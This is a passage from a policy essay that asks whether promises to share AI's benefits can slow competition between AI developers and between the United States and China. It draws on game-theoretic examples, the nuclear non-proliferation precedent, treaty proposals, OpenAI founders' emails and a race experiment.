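With 50% trust, all three laggards ask for more than the leader would pay. A deal is possible only if trust exceeds 1 − r, which is 80% here, however strong or weak the laggard is. This is because the two countries gain from agreeing only by avoiding the disaster, and that gain has to outweigh the loss from distrust. If the laggard's system had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, trust would only need to exceed 50%.

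Countries may also have more to lose than the prize. Suppose a disaster would also destroy 100 of what each country already has. If the close competitor fully trusted the leader to pay, it would then accept anything above 24, and the leader would pay up to 48. A deal would be possible whenever the competitor thought the leader was more likely than not to pay. But both governments would have to believe in the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' two-state model, a mutual pause also depended on how bad the states thought a catastrophe would be.

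Distrust matters less if the laggard can resume development. Justen suggests that China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. A laggard with an even chance of winning and 70% trust in the leader would want at least 57, but the leader would offer no more than 50. If the laggard could restart after a betrayal and still have a 30% chance of winning, it would accept 47. However, the leader would get weaker restraint, because the laggard could also restart for reasons of its own.

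The promised share must also be something the lagging country would not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through ordinary trade. In January 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and anyone with enough computing power could run free models close to the frontier. A country that turned down a deal would keep all of this, so the leader would have to offer something better or start withholding what it now sells.

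Dennis and colleagues worry that a leading country could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. Such a bargain might still slow a race, but the recipient would be making concessions to regain access it had before.

### Countries with nothing to give up, and one with a lot

At the start of 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main countries with frontier AI, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier. For most other governments, a frontier programme is almost unaffordable. A leading country could cheaply offer them good access to frontier AI in return for not building their own, and they would probably be better off accepting.

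Countries outside the AI race would do little to slow it by accepting such an offer, but their cooperation would help in other ways. A leading country needs foreign governments to enforce export controls, including those of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply equipment that is hard to replace. Small countries could also undermine safety rules by inviting developers who want to avoid them. Belfield calls such places "compute havens", by analogy with tax havens.

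Poorer countries might have good reasons to hesitate even if the expected gains from accepting outweigh the losses. A government that relied on foreign AI for its hospitals and tax offices might have to support the leader's policies to keep its access. Dennis and colleagues also point out that monitoring shared computing power reassures the leader but limits recipients' freedom to develop AI independently, which is what many of them wanted from the deal.

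For China, by contrast, access to American models would be a new benefit, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services there in January 2025. But China has capable models of its own and a real chance of overtaking, so it could reasonably demand a large share. It would also want what would most help it race, such as advanced chips and model weights. In the example, if shared technology raised the close competitor's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, the minimum it would accept for stopping would rise from 32 to 40.

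Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing with competitors mainly for a future in which the United States has become extremely dominant in AI. Limited and conditional sharing could then reassure other powers that their basic economic and security interests were safe. By the arithmetic above, a distant follower would give up the least by holding back, because it has little chance of winning. But a promise to share would also be hardest to believe then, since a dominant country would lose little by breaking it.

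### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that already had the technology promised to help them develop it. Five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons and, on disarmament, promised only to negotiate in good faith.

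The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to countries that accept the agency's safeguards, so a country that refuses inspection also loses access to supplies. Belfield counts 178 of the United Nations' 193 members as belonging to the agency.

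Most countries kept their side of the bargain, but it is hard to know how much the promised technology influenced them. Many had no weapons programme to abandon, and several were already under American protection. The bargain also gave countries some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. In the example's terms, most were laggards with a very small chance of winning, so a modest benefit was enough.

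The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to restrain some of the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

That difference in treatment has caused lasting resentment. Dennis and colleagues write that the restrictions non-nuclear countries accepted made the world safer but also created inequalities that have become more contentious over time. Belfield expects similar complaints about an agreement on AI chips. He thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits set by countries that already have what they want.

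Sharing peaceful nuclear technology sometimes brought countries closer to a weapon. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have contributed to proliferation. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Separating peaceful from dangerous uses may be even harder with AI, because the same general-purpose model can help design medicines and break into computer networks, while a nuclear power station is not itself a weapon. A leading country could remove the capabilities that matter most to national security before sharing a model, but Dennis and colleagues expect this to be difficult and think it might leave little of value to share.

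Belfield thinks AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear material in one respect, because so few companies can make the equipment. Each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have between one and three. His comparison depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. If better algorithms let developers train powerful models on ordinary equipment, controlling chips would do much less to control AI.

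The other difference is time. Eleven years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the opening of the NPT for signature, and the agency's model agreement on inspections came later still. Belfield accepts that institutions of this kind could take years or decades to build, but the scenario Gan used for the race between labs lasts 18 months.

### What treaty proposals offer in return

Belfield's plan directly adapts the nuclear one. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries met them, and promote research and benefit sharing, for example by helping members build skills and computing infrastructure. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would allow exports of large numbers of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

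The main reward in this plan is permission to buy chips, so it would cost the leader much less than aid. The promise is also easier to trust, because a country that meets the standards can buy chips now instead of waiting for a share of benefits that don't yet exist.

Belfield nevertheless expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the existing export controls, and American fears of espionage. Unlike the export controls he describes, his agreement would let China regain access to advanced chips if others could verify its assurances. But a system that excludes China cannot induce restraint in America's most important competitor in the AI race.

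The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and blockades, and argues that their "zero-sum game mindset" leaves less room for cooperation. It calls for a UN-centred system that gives all countries equal opportunities to develop and use AI, and mentions China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A government that regards export controls as illegitimate is unlikely to offer anything in return for their removal.

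*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found three kinds of incentive to join beyond safety itself: a joint AI laboratory for members, technology and resources for countries without frontier AI, and a refusal by members to trade AI products with countries that fail to meet common standards. The third draws on research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and can be enforced. A trade restriction immediately affects a country that stays out, unlike a promised share of future wealth.

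The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend does not include benefit-sharing. Public AI safety institutes would audit every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and governments would have to pause development of any model the institutes judged too dangerous. The pause would apply to leaders and laggards alike, and the treaty would need both the United States and China to join. Scholefield and colleagues expect governments to join mainly to reduce risk. Governments would therefore not have to trust a promise of future payment, but those that think the danger is exaggerated would get no extra reason to join.

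Existing programmes to share AI have a different purpose. The United States launched a partnership with $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries, and Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners committed a similar amount to AI projects in Africa. Before the 2025 summit in Paris, a French commission proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles. These efforts may win friends and customers, but as Belfield or Dennis and colleagues describe them, none pays a frontier developer to slow down.

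### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China now have a forum in which either could make such an offer. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (reported in The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

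Neither of the announced steps commits a country to share AI's benefits or to limit its own development. A channel for reporting incidents requires much less than a deal over AI's benefits, since each side only has to tell the other when something has gone wrong. It could still provide some of what Justen thinks a larger deal would need, because each government would learn whether the other keeps a small promise about AI before having to rely on a big one.

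## Why might a pledge fail to slow the race, or speed it up?

A pledge may fail to slow the race because it shares only money, and developers also want things that money cannot replace, such as control over a decisive technology or assurance that a rival they distrust will not have it. A pledge can also speed up the race by giving a company a public-spirited reason to win, helping it hire staff and raise capital, convincing voters that they need no new law, or tempting newcomers to start a programme so that someone will pay them to stop.

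The best evidence on motives comes from the early correspondence of OpenAI's founders, much of which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Evidence that pledges backfire is weaker. No publicly known study has tested whether promising people a share of the benefits makes them more willing to slow AI development.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI email archives*, compiled on the forum LessWrong). In the same email he suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, so the promise to share came with the decision to compete.

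Musk was more alarmed. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". A share of Google's profits would not have eased that fear.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders fell out over the same issue. They had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and according to OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold most of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that they would give up equity and personal control to work with him, but objected to a structure that could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that Musk feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship",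 and that they feared it too. Musk ended the talks the same day.

Money still mattered to Sutskever and Brockman, who admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. OpenAI chose which messages to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, but this exchange also appears in the court exhibits. The founders had shares to bargain with, yet could not use them to settle who would be in charge.

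### When control is part of the prize

A promise of money is a weaker inducement when firms also value control of the technology. In the first section's example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and a hurried system has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Suppose each firm also values control, and the loser gets none. When its rival is careful, a firm does better to be careful too only if the loser's payment is above the amount in the table.

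| Value of control to the winner | Payment the loser needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 45 |
| 100 | 75 |
| 167 or more | More than the whole 100 |

Once control is worth more than about 33, even an equal split of the money is too little. If control is worth as much as the money, the winner has to give away three-quarters of the money.

The best reply is to share control as well as profits. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever seemed to have one fixed demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Board seats or a veto over deployment, which a windfall clause does not offer, might persuade a firm with that fear when dividends would not.

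### National security and scientific credit

In July 2017 Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit AI and hardware company in 2018, and turn into a government project at an undecided date. In its 2024 post, OpenAI called it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

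A share of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat, especially if the rival could stop paying after it won. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario, based on accounts by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in which the United States races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, rate the scenario's risks of war and of losing control of AI as high.

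Credit for being first would be hard to share with a losing firm, but the evidence for scientific credit as a motive is weaker. In January 2018 Brockman counted one of OpenAI's game-playing systems among the two major demonstrations of the previous five years, alongside one from DeepMind. However, he also wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to publish papers, and the founders wrote far more about power.

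### The belief that one's own firm is safest

A firm may also race because it thinks it would be more careful than whoever would otherwise win. In the 2018 email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He also wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He may have meant both, but a company that is willing to step aside for a safe rival will rarely do so if it believes that it alone is close to solving safety.

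Suppose a firm thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. If a pledge splits a prize of 100 equally between winner and loser, and a disaster would leave nothing to share, the firm expects 47.5 from winning and 35 from losing. Winning no longer brings a larger share, but the firm still wants to win because it thinks its own system is safer. If both firms think this way, each will see the other's haste as the danger. Independent testing of both systems could help more than a larger share for the loser, because it might correct the firm that is wrong.

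Another problem is that a firm that sees little danger anywhere expects to gain little from mutual care. A 2016 email in the archive quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as saying that "some people fearmonger" about AI and that the danger seemed far-fetched to him. In the two-firm example, each firm expects 50 if both are careful and 40 if both hurry, because hurrying carries a 20% risk, so mutual care is worth 10 to each. A firm that puts the risk at 1% expects 49.5 if both hurry, so mutual care is worth only 0.5 to it.

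Suppose care costs each firm 2 in delayed revenue. The worried firm gains 8 from an agreement to be careful, while the sceptic loses 1.5. The sceptic gains nothing from a safer rival because it never expected the rival's system to fail. Sharing the prize does not change either firm's result, because it moves money from winner to loser and leaves the average payoff the same.

The worried firm could still pay the sceptic. Any payment between 1.5 and 8 would leave both better off, so a conditional offer can work where a general pledge cannot. But the sceptic must be very confident that it will be paid. In the previous section's example, where a leader buys restraint from a laggard, a deal was possible only if the laggard was more than 80% sure that the leader would pay. A laggard that puts the risk at 1% would have to be more than 99% sure.

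### "We must win in order to share"

A pledge can give people who care about the public a reason to want one company to win. For example, a researcher might care only about what the public receives. Any AI that works brings the public 20, and her employer promises another 50 if it wins, so the public receives 70 from her employer's AI but only 20 from a rival's. The odds of winning and the risk of disaster are the same as before.

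| Who has pledged | Public's average gain if both firms are careful | Public's average gain if her firm alone hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 16 |
| Her firm only | 45 | 56 |
| Both firms | 70 | 56 |

In one hypothetical case, an employee wants her AI firm to be careful when neither it nor its rival has made a pledge. If only her firm makes a pledge, she wants it to hurry, for unselfish reasons. If the rival makes the same pledge, she wants her firm to be careful again.

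OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. In January 2016, Sutskever explained that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The public's benefit therefore came to depend on OpenAI, or a project it helped, building the technology. The wealth of OpenAI's foundation also depends on the company's success, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) counts among the company's achievements that the foundation was on track to become "the best resourced non-profit in history".

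It is hard to say whether OpenAI's founding sped up the race. One commenter on the email archive argued that it greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competition. Another thought Musk would have found a different reason to build AI himself. Altman originally argued that someone would develop AI anyway, which also makes it uncertain what would have happened without OpenAI.

The best reply to this objection, included in the table, is a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. It would remove the argument that "we must win in order to share," because all of them would have promised to share. The argument would return if people doubted that a rival would keep its word.

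### Better recruits and more capital

OpenAI's founders knew that a good cause helps a company compete for staff. Before the launch in December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In a 2017 call about creating a for-profit company, he said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground, which Brockman later called "our biggest tool".

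The pay figures suggest that OpenAI's mission helped it recruit. In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One researcher it wanted was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google. In 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). But OpenAI also raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after its launch, so it did not rely on its mission alone. The founders' messages don't separate the appeal of sharing the benefits from that of safety, interesting research or talented colleagues.

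O'Keefe and colleagues list easier recruitment as a reason to sign, and they cite experimental evidence that employees work harder when their company gives to charity. If these effects hold, a pledge could speed up the developer that signs it.

OpenAI's profit cap helped it raise money. In January 2018 Brockman reported some appetite for donations to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investments. By March Altman was considering a deal in which four or five large companies would invest with returns capped at 50 times their money. A year later, OpenAI wrote in a draft announcement that the new capped-profit company would let it "rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent". A cap may restrain an ordinary company's investors, but OpenAI had been a nonprofit, so the cap let it raise billions of dollars and speed up.

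Defenders of a pledge can answer that extra speed isn't always harmful. If the pledge moves researchers from a careless developer to a careful one, the careful developer is more likely to win. Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* that rewarding firms that follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping their choices safe. But those rewards went to firms that had behaved safely, whereas recruits and investors reward a pledge to share, which a careless firm can also make.

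### Quieter demands for regulation and tax

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing could reduce a firm's political risk, including "harmful public antagonism" and adverse regulation. A firm would welcome a lower risk of regulation whether the regulation was foolish or necessary. Barnett and Scher judge the present light-touch approach to regulation "extremely unsafe", so in their view a pledge that prolonged it would do serious harm.

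A firm may find it cheap to give away shares to make a larger tax less likely. Giving away 5% of its shares costs a tenth as much as a one-time 50% tax paid in shares, such as the one Senator Sanders has proposed. Even without any other benefit, the gift pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the tax by ten percentage points.

Critics suspected a motive of this kind in October 2026, when Anthropic announced its public benefit fund. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of "trying to curry public favor" while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement reflected an intention for the future "rather than an act now". Neither criticism shows that a pledge has stopped a law. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that year, and Altman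 discussed sharing AI companies' equity with lawmakers from both parties. Talk of sharing may therefore make lawmakers more likely to consider public stakes in AI companies.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a related objection, moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people more comfortable behaving badly elsewhere. In a footnote, they extended it to the worry that signing would give a firm political cover. They answered that many policies are worth pursuing despite this effect, and that governments and the public should keep pressing signatories, but they did not measure the risk. Their stronger answer is that a private contract cannot override a tax, so a government could still tax the windfall. Signatories could also promise not to lobby against safety rules or such a tax, which would make the pledge less useful as political cover.

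### Paying laggards can create more of them

If a leader pays every laggard that stops, it rewards countries for starting a programme. By the previous section's figures, a country with a 10% chance of winning would accept 8 out of 100 to hold back. Suppose a convincing start costs 1 and seeing the programme through costs another 9. Racing to the end would bring in 8 on average and cost 10, so the country has no reason to begin. But if the leader pays 8 to any country that starts and then stops, the country can make a profit of 7 by doing so.

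A developer can bluff its way into being paid to stop only if the leader cannot tell a token programme from a serious one. But the leader would lose from paying even if everyone stopped, since a dozen such payments would use up nearly the whole prize. If some of the deals then collapsed, more developers would be racing than before, which makes disaster more likely in the race model.

Nuclear diplomacy is an imperfect comparison. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme, and the deal collapsed within a decade. The case shows that a country with a dangerous programme can win an offer that its neighbours without one do not get. It doesn't show that payment caused the programme, because North Korea had strong security reasons to want a bomb. OpenAI's founders entered the AI race because they distrusted Google, with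 no prospect that Google would pay them to leave.

A leader could limit payments to programmes that existed before a fixed date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a similar cutoff, recognising as nuclear powers only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. But announcing the date in advance would encourage countries to rush to start programmes in time to qualify. The leader could instead reward every country that abstains, whether or not it ever had a programme, so that no country would gain by starting one first. Paying every country in cash would be expensive, but giving them access to existing AI systems would cost much less.

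### What defenders can still claim

Investors, voters and employees paid in shares all press a developer's managers to win the race. A pledge might weaken that pressure even if it doesn't change the managers' own ambitions.

In June 2015, Altman wanted to give researchers a large financial upside that was "uncorrelated to what they build", through shares in the start-up investor Y Combinator instead of the AI lab. Staff paid this way lose little if a rival wins. By 2019 OpenAI was offering staff "startup-like equity" in its own business, which gave them a direct but capped stake in its success.

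O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that members of the public who expect a secure income in a world with advanced AI have less reason to support drastic responses to it. The same expectation might make voters less insistent that their own country's companies win, provided a foreign winner would pay them too. But the global trust in the earlier example paid each person $49 a year, so changing many votes would take a far larger payment.

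The case for settling terms early is stronger. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that people negotiate better terms while circumstances are calm than when some are already much richer and others resentful. They also cited psychological studies in which people gave more when they had committed in advance, partly because they did not yet think of the money as theirs. They cautioned that these results might apply to a firm's decision-makers but not to the firm itself. An early agreement could therefore affect how AI's gains are distributed even if it did not slow the race.

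O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the windfall clause, wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms should adopt it, all things considered, and that it might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

### Has anyone tested the idea?

No published survey, bargaining experiment or policy simulation appears to have tested whether changing the loser's promised share makes people more willing to slow AI development. One of the roughly 400 open questions in Barnett and Scher's 2025 research agenda is whether benefit sharing could help countries move from threatening one another's AI projects to a verified agreement.

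The closest experiment is the race game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, described earlier. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as companies competing for a prize of 100. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

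The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one. When both players had last chosen safety, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not establish causation.

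A promised share would be easy to test in their game. The table shows what a player earns on average against an opponent who always chooses unsafe development, using the game's payoffs and expected length of nine rounds. The last column adds a rule that was not in the experiment, under which the loser receives 40 of the 100 even if the winner has a setback.

| Maximum setback risk | Always unsafe too | Always safe, winner takes all | Always safe, loser gets 40 |
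|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 5.4 | 45.4 |
| 60% | 27.2 | 5.4 | 45.4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 45.4 |

If the winner takes everything, a player facing an unsafe opponent earns more by also playing unsafe, at every level of risk. If the loser gets 40, staying safe earns more when the risk is 60% or 90%, but not when it is 10%. Real players might not choose the option that earns more, since raising the risk from 60% to 90% barely changed their behaviour.

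A positive result would still be preliminary, because the participants were online recruits, 44% of them from South Africa, and had no reason to fear what their opponent would do with the technology after winning, the fear Altman and Musk wrote about in 2015 and 2016. A more demanding test would give the winner power over the loser in a later round, then measure how much of the prize the loser would have to be promised before either player slowed down.
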